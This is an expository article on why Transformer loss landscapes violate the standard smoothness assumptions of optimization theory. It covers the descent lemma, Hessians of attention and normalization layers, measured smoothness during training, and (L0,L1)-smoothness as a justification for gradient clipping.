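# Ill-conditioned loss landscapes in Transformer training: measured smoothness, gradient norms and the failure of standard assumptions

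## What optimization theory assumes about a loss function

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the parameters. Optimization theory has theorems on when such step-by-step methods work and how fast, and nearly all of them assume conditions on the landscape, most importantly a fixed upper limit on its curvature. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, train well in practice even though their landscapes seem to violate several of these conditions. How much that matters depends on exactly what the conditions are and where the proofs use them.

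### The loss and its derivatives

A Transformer's input is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding table turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds a weighted average of vectors from other positions to the vector at each position. The weights come from a softmax, which turns arbitrary scores into positive numbers that sum to one. A feed-forward layer then transforms each position separately, using two or more matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Normalization steps keep the vectors at a standard size. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix produces one score per token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token. Averaging over the training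 data gives the function to minimize, $f(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the list of all $d$ parameters. The standard name for this average is the empirical risk (Weissmann, 2026, *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*).

The gradient $\nabla f(\theta)$ is the vector of first derivatives and points in the direction of steepest increase. The Hessian $\nabla^2 f(\theta)$ is the $d \times d$ matrix of second derivatives. It is symmetric, so it has $d$ real eigenvalues (Garrigos and Gower, 2023, *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*). Each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector, positive where the surface bends upward and negative where it bends downward. For a model with a hundred million parameters, the Hessian has $10^{16}$ entries, so it is not computed in full.

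### The algorithms

Gradient descent repeats the update $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla f(\theta_k)$, where $\eta$ is the step size or learning rate. Computing the exact gradient takes a pass over all the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses a gradient $g_k$ from a small random batch of examples, which is right on average but noisy. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, describe large-scale machine learning as a setting where SGD has traditionally been central and conventional gradient-based techniques tend to falter. Momentum adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous move, $\beta(\theta_k - \theta_{k-1})$, to each new one, so that steps grow in consistent directions and oscillations partly cancel.

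Adam, the method of Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gives every parameter its own step size. It keeps two running averages per parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2 .$$

Both averages start at zero, so Adam divides them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ to correct the resulting bias, then moves the parameter by $-\eta\, \hat m_t / (\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon)$. The suggested settings are $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. Multiplying all gradients by a constant barely changes the step, because the constant cancels in the ratio, and in ordinary conditions no parameter moves by much more than $\eta$ in one step. Kingma and Ba's convergence theorem covered only convex losses, and its proof was later found to contain an error. *Gradient Descent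 Algorithm Survey* (2025) still lists Adam among the most common optimizers in deep learning, and *Adam under Generalized Smoothness with Second-Moment-Type Stochastic Gradients* (2026) analyzes it under weaker smoothness conditions.

Gradient clipping is a safeguard that works with either optimizer. If the gradient's length $\|g\|$ exceeds a threshold $c$, the training program replaces $g$ by $c\,g/\|g\|$, which keeps the direction and cuts the length to $c$. Under plain SGD, this means no step can be longer than $\eta c$. Multiplying all gradients by the same constant doesn't change Adam's steps, so under Adam clipping matters mainly when one gradient is far larger than the recent ones.

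### Bounded curvature and the descent lemma

A function is $L$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved:

$$\|\nabla f(a) - \nabla f(b)\| \le L \|a - b\| \quad \text{for all } a, b.$$

For a twice-differentiable loss this means that every Hessian eigenvalue, at every point, lies between $-L$ and $L$. The words "for all" are demanding. One constant has to cover the whole parameter space, including regions that training never visits. (A Lipschitz bound on the loss itself is a different condition, which limits the size of the gradient and not its rate of change.)

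The main use of $L$ is the descent lemma. Take a step $s$ from $\theta$ and add up the slope along the way:

$$f(\theta + s) - f(\theta) = s^\top \nabla f(\theta) + \int_0^1 s^\top \big(\nabla f(\theta + ts) - \nabla f(\theta)\big)\, dt .$$

By $L$-smoothness the difference of gradients in the integral has length at most $Lt\|s\|$, so the integral is at most $L\|s\|^2 \int_0^1 t\, dt$, and

$$f(\theta + s) \le f(\theta) + s^\top \nabla f(\theta) + \tfrac{L}{2}\|s\|^2 .$$

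For a gradient descent step, $s = -\eta \nabla f(\theta)$, this becomes

$$f(\theta - \eta\nabla f(\theta)) \le f(\theta) - \eta\left(1 - \tfrac{\eta L}{2}\right)\|\nabla f(\theta)\|^2 .$$

The gain from a gradient step grows linearly with $\eta$ and the curvature penalty grows with $\eta^2$, so a small enough step always reduces the loss. The bound guarantees a decrease exactly when $\eta < 2/L$, and the guaranteed decrease is largest at $\eta = 1/L$, where it equals $\|\nabla f\|^2/2L$. No larger limit would hold for every $L$-smooth function. On the parabola $\tfrac{L}{2}x^2$, each step multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta L$, whose absolute value exceeds one when $\eta > 2/L$, so the iterates diverge.

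However, the integral in the derivation involves only the gradient's change along the segment from $\theta$ to $\theta + s$, so the derivation needs less than the full definition. A loss can satisfy the inequality for the steps an optimizer takes even if its curvature is very large elsewhere or in directions perpendicular to the step.

### Convexity and conditioning

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A twice-differentiable function is convex when its Hessian has no negative eigenvalues anywhere. Every point with zero gradient is then a global minimum, which makes the assumption attractive to theorists but implausible for neural networks as a whole. Strong convexity requires every eigenvalue to be at least some $\mu > 0$ everywhere.

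The condition number $\kappa$ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest positive curvature, which is $L/\mu$ in the strongly convex case. A problem is ill-conditioned when $\kappa$ is large. Weissmann shows that with the best constant step size, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$, which is just below one when $\kappa$ is large.

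Two variables are enough to see the trouble. Let

$$f(x, y) = \tfrac12(100x^2 + y^2).$$

The curvature is 100 along $x$ and 1 along $y$, so $\kappa = 100$ and the step size must stay below $2/100 = 0.02$. At a step size of 0.019, each iteration multiplies $x$ by $-0.9$ and $y$ by $0.981$. The $x$ coordinate alternates between the two sides of the valley and shrinks a hundredfold in 44 iterations, while $y$ moves slowly along the valley floor and takes about 240. The best constant step size, $2/101$, saves only about ten of those iterations. At 0.021, $x$ grows in magnitude by 10 percent per iteration, while $y$ still shrinks. The steep direction therefore limits the step size, which slows progress in the flat direction. With a condition number of 10,000, the same hundredfold reduction would take about 23,000 iterations.

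Momentum reduces this slowdown. With the best settings for this quadratic ($\eta \approx 0.033$, $\beta \approx 0.67$), the long-run factor per step is $9/11$ instead of $99/101$. That step size exceeds plain gradient descent's limit of $2/L = 0.02$ because momentum raises the limit on a quadratic to $2(1+\beta)/L$. Adam instead uses a separate step size for each coordinate, and its first step moves $x$ and $y$ by the same amount, whatever their curvatures. The benefit depends on the valley lying along the coordinate axes. If the valley is rotated by 45 degrees, the condition number is still 100, but both coordinates have curvature 50.5, so separate step sizes have no difference in curvature to correct.

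### The standard theorem without convexity

Without convexity, the usual target is a point where the gradient is nearly zero, because finding even approximate global minima is intractable in general. Such a point may be a saddle or a poor local minimum. For exact gradients and $\eta = 1/L$, the descent lemma implies that each step lowers the loss by at least $\|\nabla f\|^2/2L$. The total decrease cannot exceed $\Delta = f(\theta_1) - f^*$, the gap between the starting loss and its lowest possible value, so after $N$ steps the smallest squared gradient norm is at most $2L\Delta/N$.

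Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, extended the argument to noisy gradients. They assumed that the noise averages to zero and has bounded variance, $\mathbb{E}\|g - \nabla f(\theta)\|^2 \le \sigma^2$, at every point the algorithm visits. The descent lemma then acquires an extra term, $\eta^2 L\sigma^2/2$ per step. Summing over $N$ steps with $\eta \le 1/L$ gives

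$$\frac1N \sum_{k=1}^N \mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(\theta_k)\|^2 \le \frac{2\Delta}{\eta N} + \eta L \sigma^2 .$$

A large step inflates the noise term and a small one makes slow progress. Ghadimi and Lan balanced the two with a step proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, capped at $1/L$, which yields

$$\min_{k \le N}\, \mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(\theta_k)\|^2 \le \frac{2L\Delta}{N} + 2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2L\Delta}{N}} .$$

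The smallest expected squared gradient norm falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of steps. Achieving this rate requires choosing $N$ in advance. Weissmann's version avoids this by shrinking the step size as $1/\sqrt{k}$ at step $k$, but its bound has an extra factor of $\log N$. Overestimating $L$ by a factor of up to $\sqrt{N}$ preserves the order of convergence, but underestimating it can push the step size above $2/L$.

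Under these assumptions, any algorithm using such noisy gradients, including momentum methods and Adam, needs at least on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ of them in the worst case to bring the gradient norm down to $\epsilon$. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*. Halving the target therefore takes sixteen times as many gradients. This rate depends on the variance bound. *Lower Bounds and Proximally Anchored SGD for Non-Convex Minimization Under Unbounded Variance* (2026) lets the variance grow with the squared distance travelled, and the worst case rises to $\epsilon^{-6}$, so each halving takes sixty-four times as many gradients.

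### Three meanings of "non-smooth"

Some functions have kinks, where the gradient jumps and no smoothness constant $L$ exists. The absolute value $|x|$ has one at zero, and so does the ReLU, an activation function that outputs $\max(0, x)$. *Stochastic Non-Smooth Convex Optimization with Unbounded Gradients* (2026) cites ReLU and max-pooling layers as the reason for studying non-smooth methods. If a function is convex and its slopes are bounded, a method that uses any valid slope at the kink still converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt N$ in the loss.

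A function without kinks can also lack a finite $L$. The curvature of $x^4$, for example, is $12x^2$, which grows without limit. Gradient descent with step 0.01 converges on this function from $x = 7$ but diverges from $x = 8$. On the interval from $-7$ to $7$, $L$ is 588, and the descent lemma guarantees descent only for steps up to about 0.0034, a third of the step that works there. A bound on curvature is enough to guarantee convergence, but the step limit it gives is often stricter than necessary.

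Finally, $L$ may be finite but too large to be useful. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, measured how fast gradients change between consecutive training steps and in many cases found values from $10^3$ to $10^6$. At $L = 10^6$, the lemma covers gradient descent only for step sizes below $0.000002$. For training purposes, a loss is therefore "non-smooth" if it has no usable constant $L$, whether or not it has kinks.

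### The assumptions to test

The classical results rest on different combinations of the following:

- Bounded curvature: a single, usable $L$ limits the Hessian's norm, if not everywhere then at least where training goes. Every step-size limit above depends on it.
- Good conditioning: the largest curvature is not many times the smallest positive one. Fast convergence depends on this, but the $1/\sqrt N$ theorem does not.
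- Bounded noise variance: one $\sigma^2$ covers the gradient noise throughout training.
- Convexity: no direction has negative curvature. Guarantees of reaching the lowest loss usually start here.
- Guaranteed descent: each step lowers the loss, on average over the noise, for the reason the descent lemma gives. Strictly this is a consequence of bounded curvature and small steps, but Tran and colleagues argue for measuring such inequalities directly, since an inequality can hold where the assumption behind it fails.

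## Why a Transformer's loss has no single smoothness constant

A Transformer multiplies trainable weights by one another, and such products are enough to rule out a single $L$. The smallest network with this property has two weights and outputs $abx$ for an input $x$. With one training example, $x = 1$ with target 1, and squared error, its loss is

$$f(a,b) = \tfrac12(ab-1)^2 .$$

### Two weights are enough

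The gradient is $(b(ab-1),\; a(ab-1))$, and differentiating again gives the Hessian

$$\nabla^2 f = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 2ab-1 \\ 2ab-1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every point on the curve $ab = 1$ fits the example perfectly, so the loss and the gradient are both zero there. The off-diagonal entries become 1 and the determinant becomes $a^2b^2 - 1 = 0$. One eigenvalue is therefore zero, for the direction along the valley, and the other equals the sum of the diagonal, $a^2 + b^2$. The sharpness, meaning the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, is 2 at $(1, 1)$ and 100.01 at $(10, 0.1)$. Near the first point gradient descent is stable for step sizes up to 1, and near the second only up to about 0.02, although both points give the same network function. Further along the valley the sharpness grows without limit, so no $L$ covers the whole plane. (The gradient stays at zero all the while, which is also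 awkward for the relaxed conditions that let curvature grow with the gradient norm.)

The Hessian splits into two parts:

$$\nabla^2 f = \begin{pmatrix} b \\ a \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} b & a \end{pmatrix} + (ab-1)\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first is the Gauss-Newton matrix, the part that would remain if the network were replaced by a linear approximation. It has no negative eigenvalues for squared error or cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. The second is the prediction error times the network's own curvature, and it can make the loss curve downward. At the origin only the second part is nonzero. Its eigenvalues there are $1$ and $-1$, so the origin is a saddle. In the valley the error is zero, so all the curvature comes from the Gauss-Newton matrix.

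Attention also lets one factor grow while another shrinks to compensate. It multiplies each token's vector by a weight matrix $W_Q$ to get a query and by $W_K$ to get a key, and the score between two tokens is the dot product of one's query with the other's key. Multiplying $W_Q$ by $c$ and dividing $W_K$ by $c$ leaves every score unchanged, and therefore the loss. But a given change in $W_K$ now moves the scores $c$ times as far, so the Hessian block for $W_K$ grows by a factor of $c^2$. Since $c$ can be arbitrarily large, the loss of the whole Transformer has no finite $L$ if that block is nonzero at any point.

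### Attention's sensitivity to its inputs

Put the vectors of $n$ tokens into the rows of a matrix $X$. One attention head then computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X W_Q W_K^\top X^\top}{\sqrt{d_K}}\right) X W_V ,$$

where $d_K$ is the length of a query and the value weights $W_V$ transform the vectors that attention averages. The input appears three times, twice of them inside the softmax.

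*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that dot-product self-attention is not Lipschitz on unbounded inputs, meaning that no constant $K$ limits the change in the output to $K$ times the change in the input. The argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Suppose token $i$ is zero. All its scores are then zero, so the softmax weights are equal and its output is the mean of the tokens. Moving token $i$ slightly away from zero shifts weight toward the highest or lowest tokens, and the output changes faster when the tokens are more spread out. At zero, the derivative of output $i$ with respect to token $i$ is $a\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + 1/n$, where $a$ is the product of the query and key weights and $n$ is the number of tokens. With $a = 1$, the derivative is 67 for the tokens $-10, 0, 10$ and 6,667 for $-100, 0, 100$. The paper warns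 of training instability when some inputs are close to zero and others are large.

Their theorem is about first derivatives with respect to inputs, whereas $L$-smoothness is about second derivatives with respect to weights. The two are related because each layer's input is the output of earlier layers. An early weight therefore affects the loss through the attention derivatives of every later layer, and the Gauss-Newton matrix contains the square of that effect.

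If no token vector is longer than $R$, attention does have a Lipschitz constant. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, bounded it by

$$\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|\,\big(\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1) + n\big)^{1/2}, \qquad A = W_Q W_K^\top/\sqrt{d_K},$$

which for large $R$ grows as $R^2\|A\|\sqrt n$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, gives the same picture of attention as Lipschitz locally but not globally. Castin and colleagues constructed inputs on which the $\sqrt n$ growth does occur. On ordinary text, with passages of up to 100 tokens, they found growth closer to $n^{1/4}$ in BERT and in a randomly initialized GPT-2, two early Transformer language models. The trained GPT-2 was an exception. Its constant could grow faster than $\sqrt n$, seemingly because the size of the token vectors varied with the length of the passage.

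Sensitivity also grows with $R$ less often than the bound suggests. Castin and colleagues proved that for almost every arrangement of tokens, scaling up all the token vectors eventually stops raising the sensitivity. This happens because the softmax then puts nearly all its weight on one token, and small changes in the input no longer shift that weight. The example with a token at exactly zero is one of the exceptions.

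### The Hessian of a Transformer layer

A head with two tokens, $x$ and $0$, and single-number weights $q$, $k$ and $v$ is enough to see how the curvature depends on the input. For the first token the scores are $qkx^2$ and $0$, so its softmax weight on itself is $p = 1/(1+e^{-qkx^2})$ and its output is $vpx$. The derivative of the output with respect to $q$ is $vk\,p(1-p)\,x^3$. If the output already matches its target, the curvature of the squared error along $q$ is the square of this derivative:

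$$v^2k^2\,p^2(1-p)^2\,x^6 .$$

The derivative contains a factor of $x^3$, with two copies of the input $x$ from the score and one from the vector being averaged. Squaring the derivative gives a factor of $x^6$ in the curvature. At $q = 0$ the two softmax weights are equal, and doubling $x$ multiplies the curvature by 64. But at $q = k = v = 1$, doubling $x$ from 1 to 2 reduces the curvature from 0.039 to 0.020, because at $x = 2$ the softmax is close to saturation and $p(1-p)$ is tiny.

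*What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh, 2024) derives the exact Hessian of a single attention layer under squared error. The block for the value weights has the same form as in an ordinary linear layer. It is quadratic in $X$ and belongs entirely to the Gauss-Newton matrix, so the loss is convex in $W_V$ when the other weights stay fixed. The query block is more complicated. In its Gauss-Newton part, $X$ appears six times and the key and value weights appear twice each. It also has a second part, involving the softmax's second derivatives, which can give the loss directions of negative curvature in the query weights. In a plain feed-forward network with ReLU activations, that second part is zero almost everywhere within each weight matrix's own block, so no single matrix has such directions there.

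*Closing the Curvature Gap* (Petrov, Kiselev and colleagues, 2025) extends the derivation to a full block by adding the feed-forward layer, the residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and LayerNorm (which centers each token's vector and divides it by its standard deviation). The formulas match automatic differentiation to a relative error below $2\times10^{-7}$. In the upper bounds derived from them, the dominant attention terms are in the query and key blocks and scale with $\|X\|^6$. LayerNorm contributes terms with up to the fifth power of the standard deviation in the denominator, so the bound becomes very large when the entries of a token's vector are nearly equal.

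These are worst-case bounds. They multiply the largest possible values of several factors that need not be large together, so the actual curvature can be far smaller. For example, if all the tokens in a sequence are identical, $\|X\|$ is as large as it can be for vectors of that length, and so is the bound. But any weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector, so the output doesn't depend on the query and key weights, and the curvature along them is exactly zero.

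The exponents also don't indicate which block has the largest Hessian entries. Petrov and colleagues trained a one-block image classifier on handwritten digits, and the value block had the largest entries both before and after training, although its exponent is the lowest. Ormaniec and colleagues likewise found much smaller entries in the query block than in the value block of a one-block GPT-2 at initialization. Petrov and colleagues read their plots as confirming the predicted scaling, but the plots don't show how the entries grow as $\|X\|$ changes, which is what an exponent describes. They also suggest that long sequences may dampen curvature, because some terms carry a factor of one over the cube of the sequence length. This is doubtful, because the factor depends on the assumption that every token attends equally to all the others, and $\|X\|^6$ can itself grow as the cube of the length.

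### What normalization changes

Normalization before attention keeps the inputs from growing without bound. LayerNorm and the simpler RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square, give every token vector a standard length and then apply a learned rescaling. Castin and colleagues point out that the limit $R$ therefore depends only on the normalization's parameters. With RMSNorm, the learned rescaling can be folded into the query, key and value matrices, which leaves only the growth with the weights.

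The price appears in the weights that come just before a normalization step. Let $w$ be such a group of weights, with nothing else added before the normalization. Multiplying $w$ by any $c > 0$ leaves the normalized output unchanged, so $f(cw) = f(w)$. Differentiating once and then twice with respect to $w$ gives

$$\nabla f(cw) = \tfrac1c\,\nabla f(w), \qquad \nabla^2 f(cw) = \tfrac1{c^2}\,\nabla^2 f(w).$$

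Shrinking the weights to a tenth of their size makes the gradient ten times larger and the curvature a hundred times larger. The function $x^2/(x^2+y^2)$ behaves this way. Every point on the $y$-axis except the origin is a minimum, and the curvature there in the $x$-direction is $2/y^2$. Practical implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which limits the curvature, but the limit is very high.

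Differentiating $f(cw) = f(w)$ with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ shows that the gradient $g$ is perpendicular to $w$. Differentiating $g^\top w = 0$ with respect to $w$ then gives $Hw = -g$, where $H$ is the Hessian. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) uses this identity for networks with several scale-invariant weight groups. The identity implies that the norm of $H$ is at least $\|g\|/\|w\|$. It also implies that wherever the gradient is nonzero, $w^\top H w = 0$ but $Hw \neq 0$. A matrix without negative eigenvalues cannot satisfy both conditions, so the loss curves downward in some direction at every such point.

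Because the gradient is perpendicular to $w$, a plain gradient step always lengthens the weights: $\|w - \eta g\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + \eta^2\|g\|^2$. Longer weights mean lower curvature, so gradient steps partly correct high curvature. Weight decay has the opposite effect, raising curvature by shrinking all weights by a small fraction at every step. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) proposes this effect as a cause of loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss during training. In its experiments, the largest eigenvalue of the scale-invariant block rose quickly and overtook that of the other weights. By the middle to late stages of training, it nearly matched the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian.

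Only some of a Transformer's weights are exactly scale-invariant. A residual connection adds the layer's input to its output before the next normalization, so rescaling one matrix changes the sum. Scale invariance is clearest in a model that normalizes queries and keys before taking their dot product. The scores then no longer grow with $W_Q$ and $W_K$, but the curvature rises as either matrix shrinks, so this design has no usable global $L$ either.

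### Attention without softmax

Softmax is the most obvious nonlinearity in attention, so it could plausibly be why the loss has no single smoothness constant. Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023) removed it in *Linear Attention Is (Maybe) All You Need (to Understand Transformer Optimization)*. Their basic model had three attention layers, no feed-forward layers, and one matrix in place of the product of query and key weights. Each input sequence contained 20 examples of a random linear function of five variables, and the task was to predict the function's value at a 21st point.

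This small model reproduced most of the oddities other researchers had found in Transformer training. Adam beat SGD, and the gradient noise was heavy-tailed, with more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. After 750 iterations, the ratio of the largest to the median curvature was 1.8 times as high under SGD as under Adam, compared with 1.7 to 3.5 times in layers of a full Transformer. When Ahn and colleagues drew the inputs from a heavy-tailed distribution, this ratio between SGD and Adam was 9.6, but with a standard deviation of 13.3. Adam's steps also ran in directions of lower curvature than SGD's, and curvature rose with the gradient norm "to a certain extent". Adam's advantage grew in deeper versions of the model, which had up to eight layers.

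The algebra makes it plausible that the loss can lack a single smoothness constant even without softmax. Each linear attention layer computes a cubic polynomial of its input, with two weight matrices as factors. After three layers the prediction is a polynomial of degree up to 26 in the weights, and any polynomial of degree above two has unbounded second derivatives. Softmax keeps attention weights below one, so dropping it removes a limit on growth. The experiments don't show that softmax is harmless in a language model. Ahn and colleagues caution that linear regression may not capture the features of language data, and that their findings lack a solid theoretical foundation.

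### The bounded-region objection

Any loss with continuous second derivatives has a finite $L$ on every closed and bounded region. A finite training run stays inside such a region, so that region's $L$ could serve as the smoothness constant for the run. Kim and colleagues make the same point about attention, which is Lipschitz on bounded inputs with a constant that depends on their range. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) bounds attention's sensitivity using the diameter of the input region.

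The objection is correct, but the resulting constant is often too large to be useful. For the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, the smallest valid $L$ on a disc of radius $R$ around the origin is $\tfrac32R^2+1$. If the disc is just large enough to contain $(10, 0.1)$, $L$ is about 151. The descent lemma then guarantees that the loss decreases only for step sizes below 0.013, even if the run stays near $(1,1)$, where step sizes up to 1 are stable.

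Choosing the region is also circular, since $L$ determines the safe step size and the step size affects where the run goes. A common solution is to use the set of all points whose loss is no higher than at the start, because a run whose loss never rises stays in this set. Here the set contains the whole valley $ab = 1$, which extends to infinity, and rescaling $W_Q$ against $W_K$ in a Transformer creates the same kind of valley. Separately normalized groups of weights cause a further problem, because one group can shrink to zero while the parameters as a whole stay bounded. *Robust Training of Neural Networks Using Scale Invariant Architectures* (2022) notes that the loss of such a network is not defined everywhere on the unit sphere.

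In the two-weight example, in the limit of very small steps, gradient descent changes $a^2$ and $b^2$ at the same rate, so $D = a^2 - b^2$ stays constant. A run that reaches the valley therefore arrives at a point with sharpness $\sqrt{D^2+4}$, which is 2 for a start at $(0.5, 0.5)$ and about 100 for a start at $(10, 0)$. The smoothness constant that matters for a run thus depends on the initialization and the path as well as on the loss function, and for a real Transformer it has to be measured during training.

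## Curvature that rises with the gradient: measured smoothness and a relaxed assumption

Researchers can measure smoothness during training with little extra computation by tracking how much the gradient changes as the parameters move, since the optimizer already computes a gradient at every step. Those who did this found that curvature varies widely within a run, and that in some networks it is highest where the gradient is largest. This pattern led to a weaker assumption than $L$-smoothness, and to a proof that gradient clipping can speed up training.

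### Estimating smoothness along a run

Let $d_t = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t$ be the step that the optimizer takes. Tran and colleagues divide the change in the gradient by the length of the step:

$$\hat L_t = \frac{\|\nabla f(\theta_{t+1}) - \nabla f(\theta_t)\|}{\|d_t\|} .$$

This costs one extra gradient per step, but it compares only the two endpoints and misses any change that reverses in between. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why Gradient Clipping Accelerates Training*, instead took the largest value over several points on the segment:

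$$\hat L_t = \max_{\gamma} \frac{\|\nabla f(\theta_t + \gamma d_t) - \nabla f(\theta_t)\|}{\gamma\|d_t\|}, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1 .$$

The segment version suits the descent lemma. If the maximum covered every $\gamma$, $\hat L_t$ could replace $L$ in the lemma for that step.

Both estimators depend on the direction of the step $d$, so neither measures the sharpness itself. On a quadratic with Hessian $H$, both equal $\|Hd\|/\|d\|$. On the earlier example $\tfrac12(100x^2 + y^2)$, a step along $y$ gives a reading of 1, although the sharpness is 100. A step with one percent of its squared length along $x$ gives about 10, although the curvature along that step is only about 2. Each reading is therefore a lower bound on $L$, and a low one doesn't show that $L$ is small, because the optimizer may not have stepped in the steep directions. Tran and colleagues found that their readings tracked the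 true sharpness closely in two small image classifiers, but this need not hold for language models.

Both gradients should also come from the same data. Otherwise the numerator includes the difference between two random samples, and dividing by a short step magnifies it. With a step of length 0.0001, a sampling difference of 0.1 can add 1,000 to the smoothness estimate.

### From an LSTM to Transformers

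Zhang and colleagues found the correlation between curvature and gradient norm in an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes text one word at a time. They trained a model with three layers of 1,150 units on the Penn Treebank, which has 887,000 words of training text, using SGD with a learning rate of 30 and gradients clipped to a norm of 0.25. They estimated the gradient norm and the smoothness every five iterations during the first pass over the data, using a tenth of the training set, which gave almost the same values as the full set. The two rose together when plotted on logarithmic axes.

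The correlation depended on the training settings. At a learning rate of 2 it was much weaker, with or without clipping. The image classifier ResNet20 showed no correlation under its usual settings, but did with clipping and a learning rate of 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clipping lets a run cross steep regions at a high learning rate. Without clipping, a high learning rate makes the run diverge, and a low one keeps it in a region where curvature hardly varies. If this is right, the correlation depends as much on the optimizer's path as on the loss landscape.

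Crawshaw, Liu and colleagues (2022) extended the test to Transformers in *Robustness to Unbounded Smoothness of Generalized SignSGD*, using five interior points on each segment. They tracked the first five epochs of a 2-layer encoder learning language modeling on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and all 400 epochs of a 6-layer model trained with Adam to translate German into English. In both models, curvature rose with the gradient norm, and a linear bound seemed to fit.

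Individual parameters followed very different lines, especially parameters in different layers, so Crawshaw and colleagues proposed a version of the condition with separate constants for each coordinate. Their plots for single coordinates are harder to trust, because they divide the change in one partial derivative by the movement of that parameter alone, even though all the others moved too. A parameter that barely moved can therefore get a very high value. *Gluon* (2025) fits separate constants for each layer using other measures of distance. *Mirror Descent Under Generalized Smoothness* (2025) reports that a similar fit holds with full-batch gradients, which rules out sampling noise as the cause.

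Tran and colleagues trained larger Transformers, BERT on web text and GPT-2 on the Pile (a large mixed text collection), each with both SGD with momentum and AdamW, a variant of Adam with separate weight decay. They also trained image classifiers. The readings, often between $10^3$ and $10^6$, rose as the learning rate fell, for example in BERT under linear decay, because a smaller step can tolerate more curvature. When Tran and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, most runs showed a rapid drop at the start, then a steady rise and finally a plateau. (These results come from the version of July 2024; the paper later took the title *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning*.)

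Because curvature depends on the learning rate, scatter plots of curvature against gradient norm are harder to interpret. Changing the learning rate during a run can change the measured curvature even if curvature and gradient have no direct link.

### (L0, L1)-smoothness

Zhang and colleagues turned the correlation into an assumption. A twice-differentiable function is $(L_0, L_1)$-smooth if at every point

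$$\|\nabla^2 f(\theta)\| \le L_0 + L_1\|\nabla f(\theta)\| .$$

Setting $L_1 = 0$ gives ordinary $L$-smoothness. A positive $L_1$ allows high curvature where the slope is steep.

The function $x^4$, which has no finite $L$, satisfies the condition because its gradient $4x^3$ grows faster than its curvature $12x^2$. When $|x| \le 1$ the curvature is at most 12. When $|x| \ge 1$,

$$12x^2 \le 12|x|^3 = 3\,|4x^3| ,$$

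so the function is $(L_0, L_1)$-smooth with $L_0 = 12$ and $L_1 = 3$. These constants are not unique. For any $L_1 > 0$, the smallest valid $L_0$ is $16/L_1^2$, so with $L_1 = 3$ even $L_0 = 1.8$ is enough. Zhang and colleagues use $L_1 = 10$ and $L_0 = 0.1$ for this function, which is slightly too small: at $x = 0.2$ the curvature is 0.48 and the bound is 0.42. The right value is 0.16.

Every polynomial in one variable satisfies the condition for some pair of constants, and so does the exponential function. For neural networks, Zhang and colleagues offer only a conjecture about why curvature and gradient norm should rise together. In a deep linear network, the expressions for the curvature and the gradient contain the same products of weight matrices and the same prediction error, so large weights or large errors tend to raise both.

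### Why clipping helps

The constant $L_1$ limits how fast the gradient can grow. Over a distance $s$ from $\theta$, its norm can rise to at most

$$e^{L_1 s}\|\nabla f(\theta)\| + (e^{L_1 s} - 1)\frac{L_0}{L_1} .$$

Substituting this into the condition shows that within a distance of $1/L_1$, the curvature is at most $e\,(L_0 + L_1\|\nabla f(\theta)\|)$. The descent lemma therefore works for short steps, with this local bound in place of $L$. A safe step size is

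$$\eta(\theta) = \frac{1}{e\,(L_0 + L_1\|\nabla f(\theta)\|)} .$$

When the gradient is small, the safe step size is close to constant. When the gradient is large, the step size is roughly proportional to $1/\|\nabla f\|$, so the length of the step is nearly fixed. Clipping behaves the same way, but with a sharp corner between the two regimes instead of a smooth transition. For $x^4$ with $L_0 = 12$ and $L_1 = 3$, the safe step size is about 0.00006 at $x = 8$ and 0.03 at $x = 0.1$, which is about 500 times larger.

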